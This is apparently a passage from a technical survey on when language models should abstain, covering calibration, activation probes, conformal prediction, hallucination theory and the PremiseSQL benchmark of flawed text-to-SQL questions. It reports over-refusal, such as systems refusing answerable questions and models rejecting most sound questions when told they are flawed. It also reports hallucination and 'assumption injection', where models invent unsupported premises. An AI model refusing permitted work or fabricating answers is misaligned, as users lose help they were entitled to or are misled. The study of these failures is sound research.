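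Models often overestimate their chances of being right. In the tests on short factual questions, four leading models from late 2025 had negative average scores when told to expect a penalty of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to give a calibrated confidence score with its answer. The paper adds that something outside the model usually has to compare this score with a threshold to decide whether to refuse.

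### Probes of internal activations

A *probe* is a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one for text-to-SQL in *LatentRefusal*. The language model reads the question and the description of the database, and the probe uses the numbers from one of the model's middle layers to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system refuses before the model writes any SQL. The language model stays unchanged. The probe has 19 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, and trains on about 300 labelled questions in ten minutes.

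The researchers compared methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean). The averages below cover four test sets, three about databases and one about reading comprehension, with the model Qwen-3-8B:

| Method | Source of the score | Average F1 | Runs of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "True" | 68.0% | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among samples | 70.0% | 10 |
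| SAPLMA | Simpler probe | 84.6% | 1 |
| LatentRefusal | Probe | 88.8% | 1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentRefusal reached 88.5%, and its probe added about 2 milliseconds to a run of about 52. Instructing another model, DeepSeek-Chat, to judge whether each question was answerable gave 83.2% without any training.

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples of each test set, while semantic entropy had none. The task also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because SQL queries that look different can mean the same thing. The surest way to check is to run them, which a system deciding whether to refuse is trying to avoid. Ren and colleagues compared the queries by their form instead, and acknowledge that this may understate how well semantic entropy can perform.

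A method that has learned very little can also have a respectable F1. On TriageSQL, one of the test sets, LatentRefusal had an accuracy of 85.0%, a precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8%. These figures imply that answerable and unanswerable questions were about equally common. Semantic entropy's F1 was 66.6%, about what a system would get on such a set by refusing everything. If the precision and recall refer to refusals, as the task's name, "refusal detection", suggests, LatentRefusal caught nearly every question it should have refused but also refused about 30% of the answerable ones.

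This kind of probe estimates whether the question has an answer, not whether the model will write the right query. "What is the largest city in Ohio?" is answerable, so a perfect probe would let it through even if the model then left the Ohio condition out of its query. Ren and colleagues also found that the probe sometimes missed near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database records gross profit.

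The probe needs retraining for each kind of deployment. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler probe and found that it performed worse on questions from a different set than the one it was trained on.

### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. *Conformal prediction* adds one by testing the score on questions with known answers. Applied to a choice among readings, it works like this:

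1. Collect calibration questions whose right readings are known and which the model did not see in training. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each question, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right reading. A high number means that the model thought the right reading unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable error level α, say 10%. Sort the numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
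4. For a new question, keep every reading whose number is at most 0.7, which means every reading with a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If exactly one reading is left, return it. Otherwise, refuse or ask the user to choose.

For "What is the size of Ohio?", the model might assign a confidence of 0.55 to population and 0.40 to area. Both readings pass the threshold, so the system asks the user which one they meant. For "How many people live in Ohio?", the model might assign 0.95 to population, which would be the only reading to pass.

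The readings kept in step 4 are guaranteed to include the right one with a probability of at least 90%. Together with the new question there are 100 numbers, and if the new question comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions. So it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to right readings, which raises the cut-off in step 3, so more readings pass in step 4 and the system refuses more often.

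The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new question could have traded places with any calibration question without changing the probabilities. Suppose the calibration questions all used column names, such as "population", and users later begin asking about "size". The model will tend to give lower probabilities to the right readings of these new questions, so more than 10% of those readings will fall past the cut-off. The unanimity rule did not need exchangeability for its precision. Some versions of conformal prediction relax this condition by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one, but their guarantee is slightly weaker.

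Even when the condition holds, the 90% is how often the set of readings contains the right one, averaged over all questions, so the answers the system returns may be right less often. Suppose that of 100 questions, 60 leave one reading and 40 leave two. If the right reading is always among the two, all ten errors fall on the 60 questions the system answers, and its precision is 50/60, or 83%. The guarantee also assumes that a right reading exists, so it covers "Who is the mayor of Cleveland?" only if "no reading" is one of the options and the calibration set contains questions like it.

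### Catching wrong turns in schema linking

Chen and colleagues' system, RTS, applies conformal prediction to *schema linking*, the step in which a text-to-SQL system selects the tables and columns a query needs. A fine-tuned language model writes the table names one token at a time, and the researchers call the first token that departs from the correct list a *branching point*. If someone corrects that token, the model can continue, though it may reach another branching point. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points.

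RTS relies on probes because the token probabilities were useless. Each probe reads one layer of the model and returns a conformal set containing "branching point", "not a branching point", or both. RTS combines five of these sets by a form of majority vote. If each probe has an error level of α, the vote keeps the right label with a probability of at least 1 − 2α. The vote can drop the right label only if at least half of the probes miss it, and since on average no more than a share α of them do, this happens at most 2α of the time. Chen and colleagues set α at 0.1, which guarantees that the vote keeps the right label at least 80% of the time.

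This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because it averages over all tokens and few tokens are branching points. If 5% of tokens were branching points, a detector that never flagged a token would still be right about 95% of them. The measured results are better evidence. At every error level tested, RTS caught a larger share of the branching points than the theory guaranteed.

The main tests used BIRD, a benchmark with large, untidy databases. Without abstention, the model chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. When RTS stopped at every suspected branching point, it answered 68.13% of questions and got the tables right in 98.89% of those. Of the 31.87 percentage points it refused, the model would have been wrong on 19.10 and right on 12.77, so four in ten refusals were over-refusals. Adding a second model to overrule doubtful alarms cut over-refusals to 2.2% of questions,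 but the share of correct table lists fell to 90.80%.

Choosing the right tables and columns does not ensure a correct query. When people answered RTS's questions about doubtful tables and columns, at least 96% of the lists were right. The same 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to write SQL, then produced correct results for 64.7% of questions, and perfect lists would have raised that only to 66.2%. About a third of the queries were wrong for reasons that schema linking could not fix, and RTS does not check the SQL-writing step. Chen and colleagues also assume that future questions resemble the training data, and they do not study cases where the two differ.

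### Checking quotations from scripture

Another method sets a limit on the error rate among the answers the system returns, which is closer to what most users want to know. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, 2026) applied it to quotations from the Quran and the Hadith (reports of the sayings and deeds of Muhammad), which language models sometimes get wrong. The work built on *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025), a competition in detecting such errors. The competition required every system to label every quoted passage, so none could abstain.

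Rushdi and colleagues collected the outputs of seven model runs for each passage and abstained when too many differed from the majority. To choose the threshold, they used passages with known labels and calculated, for each possible threshold, the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed. The same kind of calculation gave an upper limit of 1.4% on the true error rate after PRECISE's 210 new questions. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so they made the limit stricter to account for the number of attempts.

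When the system abstained on 14% of passages, it was more accurate on the rest than the competition's leading system. Abstaining on 44% raised its accuracy on the remaining passages to 94%, and the calculation supported thresholds around that level. The comparison with the competition is only approximate, because the researchers had labels for its development set but not for the final test. Like the conformal guarantee, the limit on errors holds for passages similar to those in the calibration set. A misquotation that most of the runs accept would count as agreement.

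### When the questions change

Systems in use eventually receive questions unlike the ones their developers collected. Somov and Tutubalina tested what this does to confidence scores in text-to-SQL. They used five models, among them two sizes of T5 (an older type of language model), Llama 3 and a system built on GPT-4, and four arrangements of training and test data:

- the test questions concern databases that were absent from the training data;
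- the databases are familiar, but the right queries have new structures;
- the right queries are longer than any in training;
- the questions concern one hospital database, and some of the test questions have no answer in it.

For each arrangement, the researchers used part of the test data to fit a small program that decided from the model's score whether to withhold a query. The program with the best balance withheld about 80% of the wrong queries, but 36% of the queries it withheld were correct. Across all models and arrangements, the systems returned a correct query for only 25% of requests. Two other ways of setting the cut-off withheld 87% of the wrong queries but left correct queries for only 14% of requests.

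These results probably overstate how well the method works. The program learned its cut-off from questions of the new kind with known answers, which a company won't have when its users have just started asking something new. PRECISE would tend to refuse new kinds of questions without anyone adjusting it.

The scores were also poorly calibrated at first. The researchers corrected them with standard methods that convert each raw score into a probability, again using part of the test data. The best correction lowered the Brier score of the larger T5 model from 0.17 to 0.106, and that of the GPT-4 system from 0.239 to 0.152. Giving every query a probability of 50% would score 0.25. Such corrections never rank a less confident query above a more confident one, so they cannot improve the risk-coverage curve. On the three arrangements with new databases, new structures or longer queries, the scores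 remained poorly calibrated after correction.

Results were much better on the hospital questions. With some models, only 10% of the withheld queries were right, and the corrected scores were well calibrated. Unanswerable questions were also easier to catch than wrong queries for answerable ones. The models tended to be more confident when they misread a reasonable question than when they answered an irrelevant one. Somov and Tutubalina found no clear relationship between confidence in wrong queries and the length of the queries or the number of tables and columns they used, though they had expected confidence to fall as these increased.

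## How hallucination relates to a missing refusal

People often say that a language model has hallucinated when it answers a question it should have refused. Describing hallucination as a missing refusal fits some cases well and others badly, partly because researchers use the word "hallucination" in several ways.

### False, unsupported or arbitrary

The everyday definition of hallucination is about whether a response is true. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster, which defines a hallucination as a "plausible but false or misleading" response from an AI program.

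Other definitions concern whether the output is supported. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes hallucination as text that a model produces from its general training and presents as if the evidence supported it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the text or instructions that the user supplied. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes a similar division between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the outside world. Answering "2" to "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" is an intrinsic hallucination.

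A hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover both uses of the term, is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

*Confabulation* is sometimes a synonym for hallucination, but Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with details that should not matter, such as randomness in sampling. Under this definition, a hallucination that the model repeats every time is not a confabulation.

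Four outputs show how far these definitions diverge:

| Output | False? | Unsupported by its source? | Confabulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" as Australia's capital, from documents that do not mention the capital | No | Yes | No |
| "100 °C" as the boiling point of water on Everest, from a document that gives this figure | Yes | No | Not if the model always follows the document |
| An invented expansion of the acronym PGGB | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it changes between samples |
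| "Chicago" as the largest city in Ohio, from a valid query | Yes | Yes | Only if it changes between samples |

The Canberra and Everest examples come from *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025). In the first, the model learned Australia's capital in training, but the documents it received cover only population and large cities. In the second, the document wrongly states that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude, when it boils at about 70 °C on Everest.

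In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang asked three chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for. Claude named an investment fund, DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". All three were wrong; one real expansion is Production Guild of Great Britain. Showing that any of them was confabulating would require asking the same chatbot repeatedly, since disagreement between different chatbots does not establish it.

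The last output comes from the earlier query that omitted the condition "in Ohio". If the user had asked about Illinois, the same faulty query would have returned Chicago, which would have been true and supported by the database. No definition of hallucination based only on the answer would cover this error. PRECISE would refuse that reading in both cases, because the state's name is not used in the query.

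### Grounding and truth

Karpowicz defines a response as grounded if every claim in it follows, by permitted steps of reasoning, from the evidence that someone has authorised the system to use. Under this definition, the Canberra answer is true but not grounded, and the Everest answer is grounded but not true, so neither property implies the other.

In practice, a program can sometimes check whether a claim is grounded in the evidence without determining whether it is true. If a response makes a finite number of claims, the program only needs a procedure that can decide whether each one follows from the evidence. A program that can do this for every possible claim can, in effect, determine everything the evidence implies. That is easy for a database of three states and three cities, but hard for a collection of documents in ordinary English.

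Whether a response is true depends on facts outside both the response and the evidence. If the toy database mistakenly listed Ohio's population as 118 million, PRECISE would return that number, and all its checks would pass.

### Why generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Kalai and colleagues ask why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their theory covers *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. They compare generating valid text with deciding whether a given text is valid.

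Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. (E no longer stands for evidence.) The training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces an error, and the model learns its own distribution, p̂. The model's *generative error rate*, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

The classification task is called "Is It Valid?", or IIV. Half its test items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: it accepts a text as valid if p̂ gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of test items it gets wrong is err_iiv. Theorem 1 states that

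err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Apart from two corrections, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies texts. The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the accepted texts.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

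A rejection is a mistake when the text is valid. The distribution p assigns these wrongly rejected texts some total probability, and if δ is small, the model must assign about the same total to all rejected texts. But it assigns each of them at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together get at most |V|/|E|, and errors get the rest.

A single birthday shows how the terms work. Suppose p always gives the true date, but the sample of text used for training happens not to mention this person. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". Three possible models give these results:

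| What the model does | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 1 | none | 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | none | 0% |

For the model that gives all dates equal probability, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects everything and misclassifies the valid half of the test, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but only because its δ is as large as possible.

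### Facts that appear once

A further theorem applies this to facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing some doesn't help predict the others. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data.

Suppose that of ten training examples stating birthdays, five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different town councillor's. The singleton rate, which is the share of examples about someone who appears only once, is 2/10, or 20%. A model can memorise the councillors' birthdays from a single example each. But a method due to Alan Turing uses the singleton rate to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people who do not appear in the training data, and a classifier can do no better than chance on those questions.

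Kalai and colleagues give the same figure: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact theorem is slightly weaker. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where the number of wrong answers is the smallest for any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the bound is 18%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses among the possible answers to the rest, abstaining only as often as the training text does. In the case with 100 million examples, it would have an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

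The 2023 paper by Kalai and Vempala linked hallucination to facts that appear once in the training text, but it did not allow for prompts or abstention. The newer version counts "I don't know" as a valid response and permits any number of abstentions in the training text, so adding more abstentions would not be enough to eliminate hallucination.

### What the theory assumes and leaves out

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors and that its questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions fail. The theorem about singletons also assumes that each fact has only one written form and that the answers to different questions are independent. Birthdays fit this well, but many other facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's name is some evidence of their native language, so a model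 could guess the native language of someone it has never encountered with better than chance accuracy.

The singleton rate also does not account for every kind of error. National capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, yet models have often produced invented ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because models represent such facts poorly.

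"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a separate bound for poor models and illustrates it with an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", this model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If those are the only two choices and each prompt is equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, because the model does not use the word that determines the answer.

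The theory leaves the meaning of "valid" open, so it can cover many kinds of error but does not settle which outputs count as hallucinations. It treats a long text with one false detail the same as a text that is false throughout. Above all, the bound on errors shrinks as δ grows, so it places little or no limit on a model that later training has moved far from the distribution of its training text.

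### Two kinds of calibration

In these theorems, δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often training texts and generated texts fall above the probability threshold, not by asking the model how confident it is. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities could reduce its training loss. A model can have a small δ without knowledge, since δ is 0 for a model that gives every possible text the same probability.

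The calibration of a model's stated confidence does not measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration, even though it never hallucinates.

They conclude that *aligned* models, meaning models trained further to be helpful and reliable, should be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ. People who write about a birthday usually know the date, so training text seldom contains "I don't know" where a model would need it. A calibrated model abstains about as often as those writers did, however little it has learned. To abstain whenever it lacks a fact, it has to move probability from dates to "I don't know", which increases δ. In the example with 100 million training examples, the error rate and δ must add up to at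 least 18%, so a model with no errors must have a δ of at least 18%.

A model that refuses some questions can still be well calibrated in its stated confidence. For example, it could refuse to give any unfamiliar birthday, state 99% confidence in the others, and get 99% of those right.

A model can have a large δ and still abstain badly, like the model that always gives the same wrong date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the theory, Vempala (2025) argues that later training often makes matters worse. If it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, it destroys the calibration acquired in pretraining and encourages confident guessing.

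### Whether abstention makes hallucination avoidable

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own summary of the theory, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The Decoder reported the theory as showing that language models will always hallucinate, but the theorems support OpenAI's reading. They show that a calibrated pretrained model will make errors under certain conditions, but a system that answers everything with "I don't know" makes none. OpenAI also expects that no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some questions have no available answer. A model could still avoid hallucinating entirely, because a refusal lowers accuracy without adding a false statement.

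The harder problem is how much a system can answer without making errors. Results from the 1930s imply that a program forced to answer every question in a sufficiently rich subject must sometimes be wrong. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves a limit on how much a program can answer without hallucinating when it may also abstain. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination.

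In a consistent formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program can always finish, answer "yes" to every provable statement and answer "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If such a program existed, the statements that received a "yes" would form a set that includes everything provable, excludes everything disprovable, and has a membership test that always finishes. Logicians proved long ago that no such set exists, so the provable and disprovable statements are called *computably inseparable*.

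A program could instead search for a proof and a disproof at the same time and answer when it found either. If neither existed, it would search forever. With a time limit, it would always finish and never give a wrong answer, but it would abstain on provable statements whose proofs took too long to find. A longer limit would let it answer more of them, but no fixed limit would be long enough for all of them.

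Refusing more therefore avoids hallucination in Imamura's sense, but the theorem shows that some loss of coverage is unavoidable. This limit doesn't apply to the toy database, where every query finishes. Imamura notes that in principle it also doesn't apply to simpler mathematical theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. The theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate.

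### An impossibility result about confidence

Karpowicz proves a different kind of limit, on how a model combines information from its own parts. The paper treats these parts as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and trying to influence the answer. An ideal system would have four properties:

- each part reports its knowledge truthfully;
- the credits and charges assigned to the parts sum to zero, which represents a ban on creating confidence from nothing;
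- every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part;
- the system gives the best answer that its knowledge supports.

Under the theorem, no system can have all four properties if the parts *contest* a fact, which typically happens when all of them hold the same relevant fact. Karpowicz acknowledges that the proof doesn't use the property about taking part, so the other three conflict on their own. The proof requires that truthful reporting be best for each part whatever the others do. The conflict can disappear if truthful reporting only has to be best on average, and it disappears if one available response expresses the whole relevant truth.

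Two further theorems replace the auction with probabilities. In one, the system averages its parts' forecasts. Suppose two parts assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the actual outcome. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, their losses are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. The averaged forecast assigns the outcome a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Karpowicz treats the gap of 0.22 as confidence present in the combination but not in its parts. The other theorem shows that a similar gap is always positive in a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

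A positive gap does not show that an answer is false. In Karpowicz's worked example, a tiny transformer correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", and the gap is still positive. Dividing the same network into different parts changes the size of the gap without changing the output. The paper defines hallucination as excess confidence, so a correct answer can count as a hallucination.

Refusal gives up one of the desired properties. Karpowicz imagines a model that has information that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but has none about the outcome. Saying only that it has no information about the outcome would be truthful but would leave out relevant knowledge. Reporting an agreement to cut tariffs by 15% would satisfy the user but would be an invention. Describing the talks and saying that their outcome is unknown would be truthful and more informative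 than a bare refusal, though perhaps unsatisfying. Refusal also doesn't remove the gap in the transformer theorem, which applies to the words "I don't know" as much as to any others. But it does avoid inventing the tariff cut, which is what most people mean by avoiding hallucination.

### Hallucination as a forced reading

The comparison with parsing fits best when a system has a fixed set of outputs that doesn't include "no reading", as when constrained decoding turns a question about Cleveland's mayor into a different question. The invented expansions of PGGB are similar, because a language model can continue any string of characters, including an unfamiliar acronym.

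Invented birthdays fit this explanation less well, because "When was this councillor born?" has a clear reading. A database with a birthday column could parse the question easily, and if the date was missing, the query would return an empty result. A model that invents a date interprets the question correctly but forces an answer. A refusal would still prevent the error, but it would have to come from a check on the facts, because the parse succeeds.

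Refusal is not the natural remedy for some errors. The prompt contains all the information needed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, so a system that answers "2" needs to count correctly, perhaps with a small program. A grounding check would give no reason to refuse the answer about the boiling point on Everest, because the document supports that answer.

Hintsanen comes close to defining hallucination as a missing refusal. One test asked 100 questions with no accompanying text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. Without instructions to abstain, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered every question, so each had a hallucination rate of 100%. That rate measures how often a system answers when it has been given no evidence, not how often its answers are false.

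Hintsanen also tested a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures: agreement among three samples, stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. If the average score falls below 0.45, the system abstains. Hintsanen calls this a structural gate, but it is closer to statistical abstention, because it does not check whether the text implies the answer.

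The gate's main weakness was with conflicting sources. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each gave answers that passed the gate on seven of ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other. They chose one source and followed it consistently, so the answer was stable and its words appeared in the text. Each question had one reading, but the evidence supported two answers. Simply instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all the errors on these questions, but it also made each model refuse one of ten other questions that were answerable. The models are old and the samples small, but the failure does not depend on either, because an answer can be consistent and well supported by one source while another source contradicts it.

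Open-ended writing is the hardest case for the comparison. Sources may support forty-five of the fifty claims in a biography. Refusing the whole request would discard the supported claims, so a system would need to separate the claims and check each one. But ordinary English has no fixed grammar for separating claims or fixed rules for determining what follows from a document.

A language model's output may have no agreed source to check it against. The designer of a database interface has already chosen the database as the source, but a user who asks for an essay about Ohio may not have said whether the model can rely on what it learned in training. Some requests also call for unsupported content, so inventing a mayor for a short story set in Cleveland is not an error.

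## Questions that parse but rest on a false or missing premise

The question "What is the population of the state of Chicago?" parses, even though it falsely assumes that Chicago is a state. Other questions leave out needed information. "What is the population of Springfield?" is clear if the database has only one Springfield, but ambiguous if it has one in Illinois and another in Ohio.

### Russell, Strawson and the King of France

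Linguists call the things a sentence takes for granted its *presuppositions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that trigger them. "The mayor of Cleveland" presupposes that Cleveland has a mayor, and "Ohio stopped growing" presupposes that Ohio used to grow. Presuppositions usually survive when a statement is negated or turned into a question. "Did Ohio stop growing?" still suggests that Ohio used to grow, but doesn't imply that the growth has ended. So a question can presuppose something false without asserting it.

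Philosophers have long disagreed about what happens when a presupposition is false. Their standard example is "The present King of France is bald", said at a time when France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, analyses the sentence as "There is exactly one present King of France, and he is bald". In symbols, with K for "is a present King of France" and B for "is bald":

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

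France has no king, so Russell calls "The present King of France is bald" "plainly false". "The present King of France is not bald" is also false if it means that there is exactly one king and he is not bald, but it is true if it means only that the first sentence is false. Russell needed this distinction because the king is neither among the things that are bald nor among those that are not.

Strawson (1950) rejected this analysis in *On referring*. He argued that someone who says "the King of France" implies that there is a king but does not assert it, and that if there is none, the statement is neither true nor false. Cohen (2008) explains that the sentence entails the king's existence in Russell's theory but presupposes it in Strawson's.

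The two views suggest different replies from a database. Suppose a user asks, "Does the state of Chicago have more than 5 million people?" On Russell's view the answer is "no", because there is no such state. An ordinary query also returns "no", since it looks for a row in States with the name Chicago and a population above 5 million and finds none. But the answer to "Does the state of Chicago have 5 million people or fewer?" is also "no". A user who asks only one of these questions will wrongly conclude that the answer to the other is "yes".

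On Strawson's view, the system should give neither answer. It should check whether the database has a state called Chicago and, if not, say which premise failed. Weischedel and Black wanted the same in 1980.

Strawson's approach does not suit every case, and he himself noticed that some sentences about the king seem simply false. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* gives the example "The King of France is behind that door" and endorses the explanation that such a sentence seems false because it contains another untruth besides the existence of a king. Anyone can look behind the door and see that no king is there. Similarly, a system can answer "no" to "Is the state of Chicago in your list of states?" by checking the list.

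### 1,800 flawed questions and their originals

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle faulty premises when they write SQL. It pairs each of 1,800 questions from two standard text-to-SQL datasets, Spider and BIRD, with a flawed version. One original question asks how many tweets people posted on Wednesday, which the database records. Its flawed version asks how many they are likely to post next Wednesday, which the database cannot predict.

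There are nine kinds of flaw, with 200 examples of each. For eight of them, a language model rewrote the original questions, another model rejected unsuitable results, and people reviewed the rest. For the ninth, the researchers kept the question and hid part of the database description.

Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, received all 3,600 questions with each of three prompts:

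- The plain prompt asked for SQL.
- The warning said that the question might contain errors and told the model to assess its validity before answering.
- The assertion said that the question was logically flawed and told the model to explain the problem. This was true of the flawed questions and false of the originals.

The model could return an empty query under every prompt. Two language models graded the 86,400 responses to flawed questions, and their grades agreed closely with those of human graders on a sample. The averages across all 16 models were:

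| Prompt | Flaws detected | Sound questions that received SQL | Sound questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.9% | 98.8% | not asked |
| Warning | 67.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| Assertion | 93.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

With the plain prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of the flaws. Newer GPT and Claude models did better than older ones. GPT-5.4 detected 26.1% and GPT-6.1-Sol 41.7%, but with the warning the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Among DeepSeek's models, the newer V4.1 Flash detected fewer flaws (24.7%) than V3.2 (42.2%).

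When told that every question was flawed, Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 92.3%. These rates overstate how well the assertion worked, because both models also called original, sound questions invalid. Qwen wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions, so it was rejecting nearly everything. Gemini wrote SQL for 94.1% of them but called about 30% invalid, including many for which it wrote a query anyway.

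A model can reject more flawed questions because it has become better at telling them from sound ones or because it has become more likely to reject any question. Its rejection rates for flawed and sound questions can help separate these explanations. Suppose the model assigns each question a level of doubt, flawed questions get higher levels on average, and the model rejects any question above a cut-off. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, the two rejection rates show how far apart the curves are.

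With the warning, models called about 70% of flawed questions and 17% of sound ones invalid, which puts the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. With the assertion, they called 96% of flawed questions and 68% of sound ones invalid, which puts the curves about 1.3 standard deviations apart. The stronger prompt therefore lowered the cut-off without helping the models distinguish flawed questions from sound ones. These estimates are rough because they pool 16 models that behaved very differently.

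The wording of the assertion explains part of the drop in SQL, because it contains a request for an explanation but, unlike the other prompts, no request for a query. The wording does not explain why the models labeled two-thirds of the sound questions invalid.

Most of the lost queries would have returned correct results. On the 1,726 originals whose reference queries ran reliably, models returned correct results for 71.3% with the plain prompt, 65.2% with the warning and 39.9% with the assertion. Among the queries they did write, the share with correct results rose only from 72.2% with the plain prompt to 76.2% with the assertion. If the models had mainly refused questions they would have got wrong, that share would have risen much more.

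### Contradictions and ambiguities

The kind of flaw made a large difference. These are the detection rates with the warning:

| Flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions contradict each other | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97.2% |
| Question conflicts with the database structure | An actor's email address, with no column for it | 92.3% |
| SQL cannot express the task | A forecast of next Wednesday's tweets | 90.0% |
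| Answer needs outside knowledge | Oscar nominations, which the database does not record | 86.1% |
| Concept has no definition in the data | "Serious" allergies, with no record of severity | 75.7% |
| A condition is missing | Coin prices on "that day", with no day given | 61.1% |
| Part of the database description is missing | A character's powers, with no link between characters and powers | 58.6% |
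| Wording is ambiguous | The highest "sales", which could mean orders, units or revenue | 24.2% |
| Intent is unclear | "The situation" with some users' followers | 19.3% |

Models usually detected a flaw when two things visibly conflicted or when the request was clearly beyond what the database could answer. They usually missed it when the question allowed several reasonable queries, as "What is the size of Ohio?" does. The *ABISS* tests had found the same weakness.

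Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Many analysts would take "highest sales" to mean revenue and proceed. The researchers also found clear ambiguities hard to produce. Only 200 of 4,280 candidate questions passed their review, compared with 457 of 1,108 for questions with contradictory conditions.

### Assumption injection

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures, 500 from each model, to find out how models made flawed questions answerable. In 72.6% of the failures, the model had added an interpretation, value or substitute that neither the question nor the database supported. They call this *assumption injection*.

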